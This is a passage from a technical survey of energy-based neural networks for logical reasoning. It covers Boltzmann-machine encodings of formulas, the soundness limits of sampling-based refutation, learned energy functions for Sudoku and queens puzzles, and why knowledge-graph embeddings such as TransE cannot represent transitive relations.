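Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested whether Gibbs sampling could find all the logical models of a formula. Their formulas require M letters to be true, along with at least one of N others, so 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 of the 2<sup>M+N</sup> valuations are logical models. They encoded each formula in SDNF, which needs N hidden units, then started sampling from random valuations and repeated each run 100 times. They accepted a sample as a logical model if its free energy was at most −log(1 + e<sup>cε</sup>), with c = 5 and ε = 0.5.

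Every accepted sample was correct, for M = 20, 25 and 30 and for every N from 3 to 10. The threshold of −2.58 guarantees this. In a valuation that breaks the formula, each hidden unit can lower the free energy by at most 0.08, so ten units can lower it by at most 0.8, which is too little to reach the threshold.

With 33 alternatives, the free-energy test can accept a valuation that breaks the formula. An example is the formula "exactly one of these 33 letters is true", with one alternative for each letter. When every letter is false, each alternative is one letter away from being true, and the free energy is −2.60, which is low enough for the test to accept the valuation. Using the lowest energy instead of the free energy, or checking the formula directly, would avoid the mistake.

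With M = 20 and N = 10, the network found all 1,023 logical models among roughly a billion valuations after about 7.5 million samples. Guessing valuations at random would take about 8 billion guesses on average, roughly a thousand times as many. The network still took about a thousand times as many samples as an ideal sampler, which would draw only logical models, each equally often, and find them all in fewer than 8,000 samples on average. Runs with M = 20 took about 10 seconds for N up to 8, 25 seconds for N = 9 and 68 seconds for N = 10.

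Tran and d'Avila Garcez stress that the network samples only a small share of the valuations, and that this share falls from 0.75% to 0.37% when M rises from 20 to 30. But the number of samples rises from 7.5 million to about 4 billion. The ten extra letters make the problem no harder for a person, who can see that they must all be true. Until most of these letters happen to be on, the network's hidden units are nearly always off and its visible units switch at random, so it has little to guide its search.

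Tran and d'Avila Garcez also knew before the experiment that there were 1,023 logical models, so they could tell when the search was complete. Someone using the same method to test an entailment usually wouldn't know the number, and a single missing logical model could be the counterexample.

### Harder formulas and symbolic solvers

Randomly generated formulas in CNF are a harder test. Tran and colleagues encoded them clause by clause and tried several ways of searching:

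- Gibbs sampling found logical models for formulas with fewer than 40 variables, and often got stuck in local minima on larger ones.
- Gradient methods let each letter take values between 0 and 1 and followed the slope of the free energy. They tended to get trapped above 20 variables, and adjusting c didn't help much.
- Two general-purpose optimisers, dual annealing and differential evolution, solved formulas with up to 100 variables.

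An earlier paper by Tran and d'Avila Garcez reports a limit of about 200 variables for the same two optimisers, and neither publication explains the difference. The paper calls this "much inferior to symbolic SAT solvers", and both publications present the method as a starting point that does not use those solvers' tactics.

The network came closer on maximum satisfiability, where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Tran and colleagues compared dual annealing on the network with the symbolic solver Loandra on six problems of 1,260 clauses each, with a limit of 300 seconds. Loandra satisfied an average of 1,089 clauses to the network's 1,079 and did better on five of the six problems. A gap of ten clauses may not matter when planning a delivery route, but it matters for inference because the conclusions of conflicting premises depend on the lowest-energy valuations. The network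 failed to find one on at least five of the problems.

Most leading symbolic solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of a letter and fills in every value that the guess forces. When a clause becomes false, the solver resolves the clauses responsible to obtain a new one, adds it to the list and backtracks. Every learned clause follows from the premises, so if the solver reaches the empty clause, the steps that led there prove that no logical model exists.

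Tran and colleagues say the best symbolic solvers for maximum satisfiability can handle millions of variables and clauses. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the single-core winner of the 2026 SAT Competition solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each. KIT's own solver won the 32-core track, solving 300 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

### When a failed search becomes a false conclusion

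If a search finds a state at the target energy, anyone can check that state against the premises. If it finds none, either no such state exists or the search missed it. For example, *TurboSAT* (2025) uses gradients to guide its search, testing many valuations at once and counting the true literals in each clause. If some valuation has at least one true literal in every clause, the formula is satisfiable. If none does, the test rules out only the valuations it tried. Search over learned energy functions, as in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025), has the same limit.

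If the free energy doesn't decrease after 1,000 steps of Gibbs sampling, Tran and colleagues conclude that the formula is "likely unsatisfiable". This may be a reasonable guess in some settings, but it makes refutation unsound, as a small example shows.

Ten friends will either all come to a party or all stay at home. Ninety conditionals express this, one for each ordered pair, such as "if Ann comes, Ben comes". It doesn't follow that Ann stays at home, since all ten could come. To test that conclusion by refutation, we clamp Ann's unit at 1 and search for a state that satisfies all ninety conditionals. With ε = 0.5, the target energy is −45.

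Suppose the other nine units start off. This breaks the nine conditionals that begin with Ann, so the lowest energy for this valuation is −40.5. Ben's unit should switch on, but the nine conditionals that begin with Ben are all true while he stays at home, and together they keep his unit off. The same is true of the other eight units. At c = 5, the chance that any of the nine units switches on within 1,000 rounds is less than one in a thousand. The free energy therefore does not change, and the rule classifies the formula as likely unsatisfiable. By refutation, we would then wrongly conclude that Ann stays at home.

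The energy function in this example is faithful, and no premise conflicts with another. The error comes entirely from treating a stalled search as a proof. Running the sampler longer makes the error less likely, but no fixed number of steps is safe for every formula.

Symbolic solvers face a stricter standard. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* rules require every solver in the main track to write a proof whenever it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, and formally verified programs check these proofs. KIT also entered a version of its solver that checks its proofs in real time, and the checking made it perform significantly worse overall.

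An energy-based sampler can still help a solver that meets this standard. *Probabilistic-bit Guided CDCL for SAT Solving using Ising Consensus Assumptions* (2026) uses such samples to guide a symbolic solver. Bad samples only waste time, as long as the solver drops the assumptions based on them before it concludes that no logical model exists.

### Searching for a proof instead

Pinkas's proof-building network avoids the problem because its low-energy states represent proofs, and a single proof is enough to establish entailment. In the networks above, a low-energy state represents a situation in which the premises are true, so the premises entail a conclusion only if it holds in every such state.

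The table shows the full seven-row proof of D from his example. The conclusion is at the top, so the proof reads from the bottom up.

| Row | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | resolves rows 2 and 3 on A |
| 2 | A | premise |
| 3 | not A or D | resolves rows 4 and 5 on C |
| 4 | not C or D | premise |
| 5 | not A or C or D | resolves rows 6 and 7 on B |
| 6 | not B or D | premise |
| 7 | not A or B or C | premise |

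When a unit marks row 1 as resolved, rows 2 and 3 must also be in the proof. Those rows must be justified in turn, and so on until every branch ends in a premise. A bias lowers the energy of states that include row 1. If no proof fits within the available rows, the lowest-energy states leave row 1 out, even though they lose this reduction.

Search errors do less damage when the network displays its proof. A network stuck in a local minimum may miss a proof that exists or display one with a faulty step. Anyone can find a faulty step by checking the rows one at a time, so a user who does this will never accept a conclusion that doesn't follow. The network can still miss conclusions that do follow, so with this check it is sound but incomplete.

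Long proofs are the weak point, because the largest part of the network grows with the cube of the allowed proof length. Doubling that length makes this part about eight times larger. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. For premises like these, the network would be impractically large even if the search were perfect.

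Contradictory premises also behave differently than in penalty logic. Pinkas allows a row to be a weakened copy of another, with extra literals added to the clause. The network can derive the empty clause from "P" and "not P", then weaken it to any Q. Explosion therefore holds, with a proof of four rows. Pinkas suggests adding small penalties that favor shorter or more reliable proofs, but they don't block this proof when it is the only proof of Q.

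### Narrowing bounds instead of settling

*Logical Neural Networks* (2020) also describes networks that carry out steps of inference, but they have no energy function and no random states. Each neuron stands for a proposition or for one connective in a formula, and holds a lower and an upper bound on a truth value between 0 and 1. If nothing is known about a proposition, its bounds are 0 and 1. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, the network has found a contradiction.

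Inference alternates between an upward pass, which computes bounds for a formula from the bounds of its parts, and a downward pass, which computes bounds for the parts from those of the whole. If "P or Q" is true and P is false, the downward pass raises the lower bound of Q to 1, which is disjunctive syllogism. If P and both conditionals of the transitivity example are true, it raises the lower bound of Q to 1, then that of R. Bounds can only tighten, so the network can't oscillate, and the paper proves that it converges in finite time.

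A sampling RBM has binary units, so it has to show R as on or off even when P is false, and a reader could mistake that value for a conclusion. The separate "unknown" state prevents this because R keeps the bounds 0 and 1.

The paper tested the method on a standard benchmark of 14 queries about a fictional university, with 102,707 stated facts. The network converged after three passes and returned every correct answer and no wrong ones. Only one of the three symbolic systems in the comparison did as well.

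However, the two passes don't find every classical consequence. Suppose "if P then Q" and "if Q then R" are true and nothing is known about P, Q or R. Neither pass can tighten any bound, so "if P then R" remains unknown even though it follows. The passes also miss resolution, which infers "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R", because those premises don't fix the value of any single letter.

Refutation works in both cases. Setting "if P then R" to false makes P true and R false. The first conditional then makes Q true, the second makes R true, and the bounds on R contradict each other. But refutation fails on the clauses "P or Q", "P or not Q", "not P or Q" and "not P or not Q". They cannot all be true in two-valued logic, yet the passes leave both letters unknown. This can happen because the network uses real-valued logic, and in one common version all four clauses are completely true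 when P and Q are both 0.5.

To expose this contradiction, one has to try P as true and then as false. Either choice forces Q to be both true and false. Symbolic solvers routinely make such guesses, and in the worst case each additional letter can double the number of cases to try.

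## Energy functions learned from examples

A network can also learn its energy function from examples, such as solved puzzles. Training lowers the energy of the examples and raises the energy of other states. This avoids having to write down the rules, but there is no proof that the lowest-energy states are the logical models of those rules.

### What the examples leave open

Training a Boltzmann machine compares how often two connected units are on together in two conditions, first with training examples clamped on the visible units and then with nothing clamped. If the units are on together more often with examples clamped, training increases the weight between them, which lowers the energy of every state with both units on. If they are on together more often with nothing clamped, training reduces the weight.

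Suppose the data come from a world where "if P then Q" and "if Q then R" both hold. In the order P, Q, R, the states that satisfy both rules are 000, 001, 011 and 111, but suppose 001 never appears in the data. Tran and colleagues show that training can fit N examples by giving each a probability of about 1/N and every other state a probability near zero, so 001 gets a high energy. When R is clamped at 1, Q then switches on, because Q is true in both examples where R is true. The network has learned a false rule, "if R then Q", even though it fits its data perfectly.

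Real training sets leave out far more than one state. With thirty letters, a thousand examples cover less than a millionth of the valuations. A useful network has to give low energy to some states outside the training set. The data don't determine which ones, so the result depends on the network's structure and how training proceeds.

The opposite error also occurs, in which a forbidden state keeps a low energy. The unclamped phase raises the energy only of states that the machine visits, so nothing corrects the energy of a forbidden state that the machine never reaches during training.

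### Rules as a starting point

One way to fill the gaps is to start from known rules. Tran and colleagues built a Logical Boltzmann Machine from clauses of background knowledge, added 50 hidden units with random weights, and trained the whole network on data. They compared it with an ordinary RBM that had 100 hidden units and no rules, and with published results for Aleph, a symbolic program that learns rules, and CILP++, another neurosymbolic system. The tasks were to classify chess endgames and to predict whether molecules cause mutations, relationships in a university department, and four properties of candidate Alzheimer's drugs. The table gives the cross-validation scores in percent.

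| Data set | Aleph | CILP++ | RBM | Logical Boltzmann Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 80.85 | 91.70 | 95.55 | 96.28 |
| Chess endgames | 99.60 | 98.42 | 99.70 | 99.80 |
| University | 84.91 | 70.01 | 89.14 | 89.43 |
| Alzheimer's: amine | 78.71 | 78.99 | 79.13 | 78.25 |
| Alzheimer's: acetyl | 69.46 | 65.47 | 62.93 | 66.82 |
| Alzheimer's: memory | 68.57 | 60.44 | 68.54 | 71.84 |
| Alzheimer's: toxic | 80.50 | 81.73 | 82.71 | 84.95 |

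The Logical Boltzmann Machine did best on five of the seven data sets. But on the first three, it beat the ordinary RBM by less than one point, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The rules made a clearer difference on the last three, where they added between two and four points.

These scores don't show whether the network still represented the rules after training. Training could change every weight, including those that encoded the rules. Tran and colleagues intended this so that data could correct a bad rule, but they don't report which rules still held afterwards. If training always reached the same best fit regardless of the starting weights, the initial rules would have no effect on the trained network.

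The learned part of the energy could outweigh the rules even if the weights that encode them are frozen. In the clause-by-clause encoding, breaking a clause raises the energy by ε, so the rules are safe if the learned part varies by less than ε across all states.

The scores also cover only one direction of inference, because Tran and colleagues trained both machines to predict a single unit, y, from the others. Such training can leave inferences in other directions undetermined. For example, the two-unit network for "if A then B" has energy A − AB, and subtracting 2A gives −A − AB. With A clamped, the two networks make exactly the same predictions about B, since the subtracted term is the same whether B is on or off, so no amount of data on predicting B from A would distinguish them. But with B clamped at 0, the original network correctly turns A off, while the altered one turns A on.

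### Learning one constraint and adding up copies

More recent systems use deeper networks instead of Boltzmann machines and gradient descent instead of Gibbs sampling. In 2022, Yilun Du and colleagues trained an energy function by running descent on it and adjusting the weights so that the descent ended at the right answer. Their successor system, IRED (2024), drew on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes IRED as using a sequence of energy landscapes that change gradually during the search.

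Diffusion training adds random noise to a correct answer and adjusts the slope of the energy at the resulting point so that a step downhill removes some of the noise. This doesn't guarantee that the correct answer ends up at the minimum, so IRED adds a second objective that trains the model to give correct answers lower energy than wrong ones.

*Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* uses both objectives, but trains the network on a single constraint instead of a whole problem. In one experiment, the constraint is a clause of three literals. The network receives three truth values and three signs showing whether each letter is negated. It learns to give higher energy to the one assignment that breaks the clause than to the seven that satisfy it. To solve a formula, the method applies the network to each clause and adds up the energies.

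This largely removes the problem of unseen states, at least for a single clause. There are only eight patterns of signs and eight assignments, so training can cover all 64 cases. Errors can still arise when the clause energies are added. Suppose the learned energy is between 0 and s when an assignment satisfies the clause, and at least g when it breaks it. With M clauses, an assignment that satisfies them all can have a total energy as high as Ms, while one that breaks a single clause can have a total as low as g. The sum is certain to rank them correctly only if Ms is less than g. With 91 clauses, s must be below about 1.1% of g. A hand-written clause energy has s = 0, so any number of clauses can be added without causing this error.

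The summed energy solved 57 of 100 satisfiable formulas with 20 letters and 91 clauses. Adding energies can create minima at invalid answers, so the paper introduces further training on complete formulas with 10 to 20 letters. After this training, the summed energy solved 91 of the 100 formulas, while the best rival neural method solved 58. The earlier result of 57 is better evidence for composition, because the network had learned only from single clauses at that point.

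Search also contributed. The method moves many candidate answers toward lower energy in parallel, regularly copying those with low energy and dropping others. The final system solved 30 formulas with 8 candidates and 91 with 1,024.

The same paper covers the eight queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with no two attacking each other. The network learned from the eight rows of one solved board that a row holds exactly one queen. The method then applied this constraint to every row, column and diagonal, and produced 97 valid boards in 100 attempts.

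But the real rule for diagonals is "at most one queen". Every solution leaves 14 of the 30 diagonals empty and so breaks the "exactly one queen" constraint 14 times. Suppose each line without exactly one queen adds 1 to a board's penalty. The solution with queens in rows 1, 5, 8, 6, 3, 7, 2 and 4 of columns 1 to 8 then has a penalty of 14. Adding two more queens in row 1, in columns 2 and 4, adds 3 to the penalty because one row and two columns now have too many queens, but it also fills four empty diagonals, so the invalid board has a lower penalty of 13.

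The trained energy may be less crude than this. The step that reads off the answer also places queens one at a time and stops at the first conflict, so it would never output the extra queens. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and considered a separate network for the diagonals, but the single network worked better even though its energy function was less faithful.

### Training the descent

The Energy-Based Transformers of 2025 also search for an answer by minimising a learned energy. Chen and colleagues do this with an internal state, z, which holds a list of numbers for each cell of a puzzle. The state starts as random noise and moves downhill in energy, with some noise added at each step. A separate part of the network, the readout, translates z into digits.

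Training runs the descent for 15 to 21 steps at a time, compares the digits from the last seven steps with the correct solution, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A second objective encourages the state to stop moving when the answer is right and to keep moving when it is wrong. Neither objective includes the value of the energy, so training shapes the energy's slope, and any tendency for correct answers to have lower energy is a by-product.

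The system uses the energy's slope to improve its current answer, stops when the slope is small, and uses the energy's value to choose among answers from separate runs. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of 422,786 hard test puzzles, one run solved 99.4%, and choosing the lowest-energy answer from five runs solved 99.9%. The network has 1.8 million parameters and learned from 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 variants made by transformations such as relabelling the digits.

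When a directly learned update replaced descent on the energy function, with most other things kept the same, the single-run score fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. The energy function clearly helps with solving, but that doesn't show that it represents the rules.

In the queens experiments, accuracy was lower when training treated valid answers as wrong. Many partly filled boards have several correct completions. When training compared each run with a single stored completion, the system got 65% of 8 × 8 boards right, or 72% when it trained on the better of two runs. When training accepted the closest valid completion, the score rose to 100%. Using a single stored completion caused the same problem as the incomplete data in the transitivity example, where a missing logical model counted as an error.

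### Counting what never happens

*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a network that stores what it learns as an explicit list of prohibitions. The Sudoku version has a unit for each digit in each cell, 729 in all, and allows one digit per cell by design. To learn the other rules, it searches 1,000 solved grids for pairs of units that are never active together and groups that always have the same number of active units. The result is 243 groups and 7,290 forbidden pairs within them. These are exactly the row, column and box rules of Sudoku, and one can check this without solving a puzzle.

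The network's energy changes as it runs, because the penalty for a broken rule grows for as long as the rule stays broken. This eventually forces the state to change, and the network solved all 422,786 puzzles. When He and Wu ran 1,000 of them with the same rules but fixed penalties, which makes it an ordinary energy-based network, every run stopped at a wrong grid. A network with correct rules can therefore score 0% or 100%, depending on how it searches.

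A second method is closer to the training of a Boltzmann machine. The network alternates between solved grids and "dreams", which it generates by running freely. Training strengthens the prohibition on pairs that occur in dreams and weakens it on pairs that occur in solved grids. After 60 rounds, the network had stored 98.6% of the 7,290 prohibitions. It missed the rest because its dreams never violated them, but a final step recovered them from the groups they belong to.

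He and Wu also measured the errors caused by missing examples. They invented worlds of 24 on-off units with 18 hidden prohibitions and trained the network on different numbers of permitted states. The network found every hidden prohibition each time but also learned false ones. Each row's ranges cover three worlds.

| Training states | False prohibitions | New permitted states wrongly forbidden |
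|---|---|---|
| 125 | 250–340 | 68–76% |
| 250 | 71–88 | 23–43% |
| 500 | 4–27 | 3–9% |
| 1,000 | 0–2 | 0–0.4% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% |

Every false prohibition concerned a pattern absent from the training data. For Sudoku, He and Wu remove these prohibitions with a filter that keeps a forbidden pair only if it lies within one of the groups. With 100 solved grids, 72,306 pairs were missing by chance, and the filter removed all the resulting prohibitions.

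The filter works because every Sudoku rule requires exactly one of nine units to be on. In the transitivity example, it would discard the correct rule "if P then Q", because "P true" and "Q false", although they never occur together, belong to no group with a constant number of active units. For tasks laid out on a chain or grid, He and Wu instead forbid any combination of neighbouring values that never appeared in training, which again risks forbidding valid combinations.

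### Telling a learned rule from a good solver

A network that scores well on familiar puzzles may have learned the rules or something narrower. In *What must be built in?* (Gao and Huang, 2026), small networks without an energy function learned 4 × 4 Sudoku, and those that produced a full solution largely recalled grids from training. A network is much less likely to recall whole grids in 9 × 9 Sudoku, which has far more of them, but it could still rely on patterns that fail on puzzles unlike those it was trained on.

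Five tests would help to separate the two explanations: trying larger problems, combining constraints that the network learned separately, clamping the usual outputs to infer the usual inputs, supplying premises that have no solution, and comparing the energy of correct answers with that of slightly wrong ones. The table shows which tests each paper ran.

| Test | *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* | Chen and colleagues | He and Wu |
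|---|---|---|---|
| Larger problems | yes | no | yes |
| Recombined constraints | yes | no | yes |
| Reversed clamping | no | no | no |
| No solution | no | no | one puzzle |
| Near misses | averages for queens | only errors the search reached | only errors the search reached |

**Larger problems.** The summed clause energy solved 43 of 100 formulas with 50 letters and 218 clauses. Its answers to the other 57 broke an average of only about 1.4 clauses. The paper doesn't compare the energies of these answers with those of correct ones, so the failures could come from the search or the energy function. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, the method left an average of 3.4 conflicts on graphs of 8 to 12 points that were all connected to each other, even though solving such a graph only requires giving every point its own colour.

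He and Wu trained a network to track the combined effect of successive rearrangements of five objects. It learned from sequences of up to 40 steps, then got every position right in all 1,000 test sequences of 1,000 steps. None of the transformers they trained for comparison got a whole sequence right at 100 steps or more. The network had stored a list of which arrangement can follow which, and that list is the same for sequences of any length. He and Wu also solved mazes with 64 times the area of the training mazes, but this is weak evidence of learning, because they built the search procedure into the network and fitted only two minor choices to data.

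**Recombined constraints.** X-Sudoku adds one rule to ordinary Sudoku: each diagonal must contain every digit once. He and Wu used standard grids to learn the ordinary rules, and grids that obeyed only the diagonal rule to learn that one. With the two sets of rules combined, the network solved all 200 X-Sudoku puzzles in the test, though it had never seen an X-Sudoku grid. It solved none with the ordinary rules alone. The clause experiment also tests recombination, since each formula is a new combination of clauses.

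It is unclear how to run this test on Energy-Based Reasoners. Two separately trained networks would have different internal codes, so adding their energies for the same z would have no obvious meaning.

None of the three papers tested reversed clamping directly. Sudoku comes fairly close, because a cell given in one puzzle is unknown in another. The rearrangement task would allow a stricter test, clamping the final arrangement and inferring a missing step, but He and Wu ran it only forwards.

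He and Wu made a Sudoku puzzle unsolvable by adding one contradictory digit. The penalties for the row and box that the digit overfilled kept growing at a steady rate, which showed where the conflict was. Their theorem guarantees such growth only if the constraints can't hold even on average over time. It doesn't cover some contradictions, including the set of all four two-literal clauses on P and Q, which Logical Neural Networks also missed. If P and Q are each true half the time, each clause has one true literal on average, which is enough to satisfy it on average.

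The other two papers used only problems with solutions. A learned energy usually has no known target value, so a contradiction can't be detected by missing the target, as it can with a hand-written encoding. The state of Chen and colleagues' system tends to keep changing when its answer is wrong, so it might never settle when given an impossible puzzle, but they did not try one.

In the eight queens problem, the learned energy averaged 130.8 on correct boards, 137.3 on boards with one misplaced queen and 151.4 on random boards. These averages are in the right order, but they don't show how often a wrong board has a lower energy than a correct one.

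Energy-Based Reasoners gives an upper limit on how often a wrong Sudoku answer had lower energy than a correct one. When the system chose the lowest-energy answer from eight runs, it was wrong on 0.08% of the test puzzles, or about 340. This is an upper limit because all eight answers may have been wrong for some of those puzzles. It covers only wrong answers that the search reached. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how the energy changes when two digits in a correct grid are swapped.

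Mazes were harder. An early version of the energy function sometimes gave a long detour a lower energy than the shortest path, because each cell on the path could lower the total. Chen and colleagues fixed this by preventing any cell from contributing a negative amount. Even then, the lowest-energy answer from five runs was not a shortest path in 5.2% of the test mazes.

He and Wu's complete network never stopped at a wrong Sudoku grid, but versions without some of the growing penalties often did, even though they had the same rules.

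### Is the energy right elsewhere?

The best argument for learning energy functions is that they can be combined. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, explain this with two sets, A and B. Each set has an energy function that equals 0 for its members and a large number C for everything else. The sum of the two functions is 0 only for members of both sets, so adding energies acts as "and". X-Sudoku shows that this can work with rules learned from separate data.

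Dai and Du represent "or" with the energy −log(e<sup>−E<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>−E<sub>B</sub></sup>), which is about 0 for members of only one set but −log 2, or about −0.69, for members of both. This energy is low wherever it should be, but it is lowest when both alternatives are true. The same happens in a hand-built encoding when the alternatives are not exclusive. Taking the smaller of the two energies avoids this problem.

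Dai and Du also argue that one energy over all the variables serves every direction of inference, since a user can fix any of the variables and search over the rest. This is mathematically true, but the quality of the answers depends on how accurate the energy is in the region being searched. In the example with −A − AB, the same energy was used in both directions and gave a wrong answer in one. Dai and Du themselves say that successful composition depends on the accuracy and relative scale of the parts, as well as on the search.

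However, a benchmark tests very little of the energy function. Each Sudoku puzzle tests only whether the correct grid has lower energy than the other ways of filling in the empty cells that the search finds. An energy function can therefore score 99.9% or even 100% and still have serious errors for all the grids that were never compared.

In Sudoku, finding a logical model also amounts to drawing a conclusion, because each puzzle has one solution and every digit in it follows from the clues. The queens boards often have several solutions, so a conclusion must hold in all of them. In 20 runs per board, Energy-Based Reasoners found 98.1% of the completions they could have found for 8 × 8 queens and 92.0% for 10 × 10. These rates are well above those of earlier methods, but any missed completion could be a counterexample to a conclusion.

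He and Wu have the strongest evidence of learned rules, because anyone can compare their list with the rules of Sudoku. So far, the evidence for Energy-Based Reasoners shows only excellent puzzle-solving. That may be enough for a Sudoku player, who can easily spot a wrong grid. It is less reassuring when people use a learned energy function because nobody knows the rules. They then have no independent way to check the answer.

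## Scoring functions for relations and the limits on transitivity

The energy functions of puzzle-solving networks are too complicated for anyone to prove much about them. Some other learned energy functions are short formulas that score whether a relation such as "is the capital of" holds between two people, words or cities, each represented as a point in space. One can often prove which rules such a formula can obey, whatever the training data.

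### Relations as translations

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Most of these graphs have large gaps. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Freebase, a large public graph that lacks a place of birth for over 93% of the people in it. Knowledge-graph embedding is meant to fill these gaps by learning a position for each entity and a geometric operation for each relation.

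Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, which they describe as an energy-based model. Each relation is a vector r, and the energy of "x is related to y" is the distance from x + r to y:

E(x, r, y) = ‖x + r − y‖

If Paris is at (1, 2) and "capital of" is the vector (3, 0), the energy is 0 for a country at (4, 2) and 5 for one at (4, 7). Training takes a known triple, replaces one of its entities with a random one, and adjusts the vectors until the true triple's energy is lower than the false one's by a set margin. Bordes and colleagues designed TransE mainly for hierarchies, where the same vector can represent going down one level from any point.

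They used the energies only to rank candidates. In 89.2% of tests on WordNet, a database of English word meanings, the correct entity was among the ten with the lowest energy. Drawing conclusions also requires a cutoff, so suppose a triple counts as true when its energy is at most δ.

### Why a translation cannot be transitive

A relation is transitive if, whenever x is related to y and y is related to z, x is also related to z. For example, "is an ancestor of" is transitive, but "is a parent of" is not.

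In TransE, the points that x is related to form a ball of radius δ centred on x + r. A second step from those points reaches every point in a ball of radius 2δ centred on x + 2r. The relation is transitive only if the second ball fits inside the first, which requires δ to be 0. The balls are then the single points x + 2r and x + r, which coincide only if r is also 0. The only transitive relation is therefore the trivial one that relates entities at the same point.

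Bordes and colleagues note that a zero vector represents an equivalence relation, such as "is a sibling of". With a positive cutoff δ, the relation becomes "is within δ of", which is not an equivalence relation because two distances of at most δ can add up to more than δ, so transitivity fails.

Unlike the failure of transitivity for penguins, which came from exceptions, this one happens even when the data are consistent. If training brought the energies of all three triples in a transitive example down to 0, r would have to be 0 and x, y and z the same point.

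The proof assumes that entities can lie anywhere. If they instead all lie on a line between 0 and 1, with r = 0.55 and δ = 0.45, the relation accepts steps of between 0.1 and 1. Two such steps add up to at least 0.2, and no two points are more than 1 apart, so transitivity holds. But a chain can have at most ten steps. The original TransE keeps every entity's vector at length 1, which allows a similar exception. With Euclidean distance, a translation of length 10 and a cutoff of 9.75 give a transitive relation, again only with short chains.

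### An order that is transitive by design

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, chose a formula with transitivity built in. They wanted to represent relations such as "a woman is a person" and "a person is an organism". Each concept is a list of non-negative numbers, and x falls under y when every number in x is at least as large as the matching number in y. The energy measures how far a pair is from satisfying this:

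E(x, y) = Σ max(0, y<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

If "woman" is (3, 2) and "person" is (2, 1), the energy of "a woman is a person" is 0 and the energy of "a person is a woman" is 2. The most general concept is at (0, 0), and every other concept falls under it.

If every number in x is at least as large as the corresponding number in y, and the same holds for y and z, then it also holds for x and z. The relation defined by the zero-energy pairs is therefore always transitive. Even random vectors would satisfy this rule, although they would represent most of the facts incorrectly.

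Transitivity also spreads mistakes, because when a false pair has zero energy, every pair that follows from it does too. In a small two-dimensional example, Vendrov and colleagues' vectors put every true pair in order, but also two false ones.

The main test used 838,073 pairs from WordNet, covering 82,192 concepts and including the pairs that follow by transitivity. Vendrov and colleagues held back 4,000 pairs for testing and mixed in false ones. Order embeddings with 50 numbers per concept classified 90.6% correctly. A symbolic method that accepts a pair only if it follows by transitivity from the known pairs classified 88.2% correctly. Replacing the ordering energy with a symmetric distance lowered the embeddings' accuracy to 84.2%.

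The symbolic method's mistakes are presumably almost all true pairs that it missed because they don't follow from the known ones. The embedding had to guess some of these correctly to beat it. Its score therefore reflects guessing as well as deduction, and doesn't show whether the embedding accepted every pair that did follow.

### How error adds up along a chain

Training rarely brings every true pair to exactly zero energy, so Vendrov and colleagues chose a cutoff that worked well on validation pairs, but any cutoff above zero removes the guarantee of transitivity.

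Suppose the cutoff is 0.04, and six concepts differ in only one number, which is 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 in order. Each concept's number should be at least as large as the next one's, but it is 0.2 smaller. Each of the five links in the chain therefore has an energy of 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.04, and just passes.

| Links from the first concept | Shortfall | Energy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
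| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | no |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | no |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | no |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | no |

In general, k links that each pass a cutoff of c can produce an energy of up to k<sup>2</sup>c, because the shortfalls add and the energy squares the total. Training tried to push the energies of false pairs above 1.00, the last energy in the table. The exact order in this example runs the other way, since the sixth concept falls under the first with zero energy.

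This is the worst case. If the five shortfalls were in five different numbers, with no slack elsewhere, the energy from end to end would be only 0.20, though that still fails. Slack in some links can also cancel shortfalls in others. Each link would need an energy of at most 0.0016 to guarantee that the ends of any five-link chain pass at 0.04. Training directly on the long-range pairs, as Vendrov and colleagues did, should also help. WordNet's chains can be long, with eight links between "cat" and "organism".

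They also used the energy to match captions with photographs, treating a caption as more general than the image it describes. For this task they gave every vector the same length, so no two different points can be exactly in order. The ordering energy still did slightly better than a symmetric one, ranking the right caption first 46.7% of the time instead of 45.4%. Transitivity never applied because there were only two levels, captions and images.

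### What it means to capture a rule

A model can fit every fact about a transitive relation without satisfying the transitivity rule. For example, if five people are at positions 1 to 5 on a line, TransE with r = 2.5 and δ = 1.5 accepts steps of 1 to 4, so it represents "comes before" perfectly for these five people. If a sixth person joins at position 6, the model accepts that the first comes before the fifth and the fifth before the sixth, but rejects that the first comes before the sixth.

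The literature therefore uses a stricter test. *Less Is MuRE* (Charpenay and Schockaert, 2025) treats each relation as a region, the set of all pairs of points that it accepts. A model captures a rule if the rule holds for every choice of points in the permitted space, including points that no entity currently occupies. Ideally, a model would capture exactly the rules that a given set of rules entails. This resembles faithful encoding, with a region of space in place of a set of lowest-energy states.

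Whether a model can capture a rule may depend on the cutoff. Liu and colleagues say that TransE cannot capture symmetry, the rule that takes "x is related to y" to "y is related to x". This is true when the cutoff is zero, except for the trivial relation. But if r is 0 and the cutoff δ is positive, the relation is "is within δ of", which is symmetric. Charpenay and Schockaert prove that regions based on TransE can capture any set of symmetry rules. A positive cutoff does not help with transitivity in the same way, because "is within δ of" is not transitive.

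### Which rules fit which shapes

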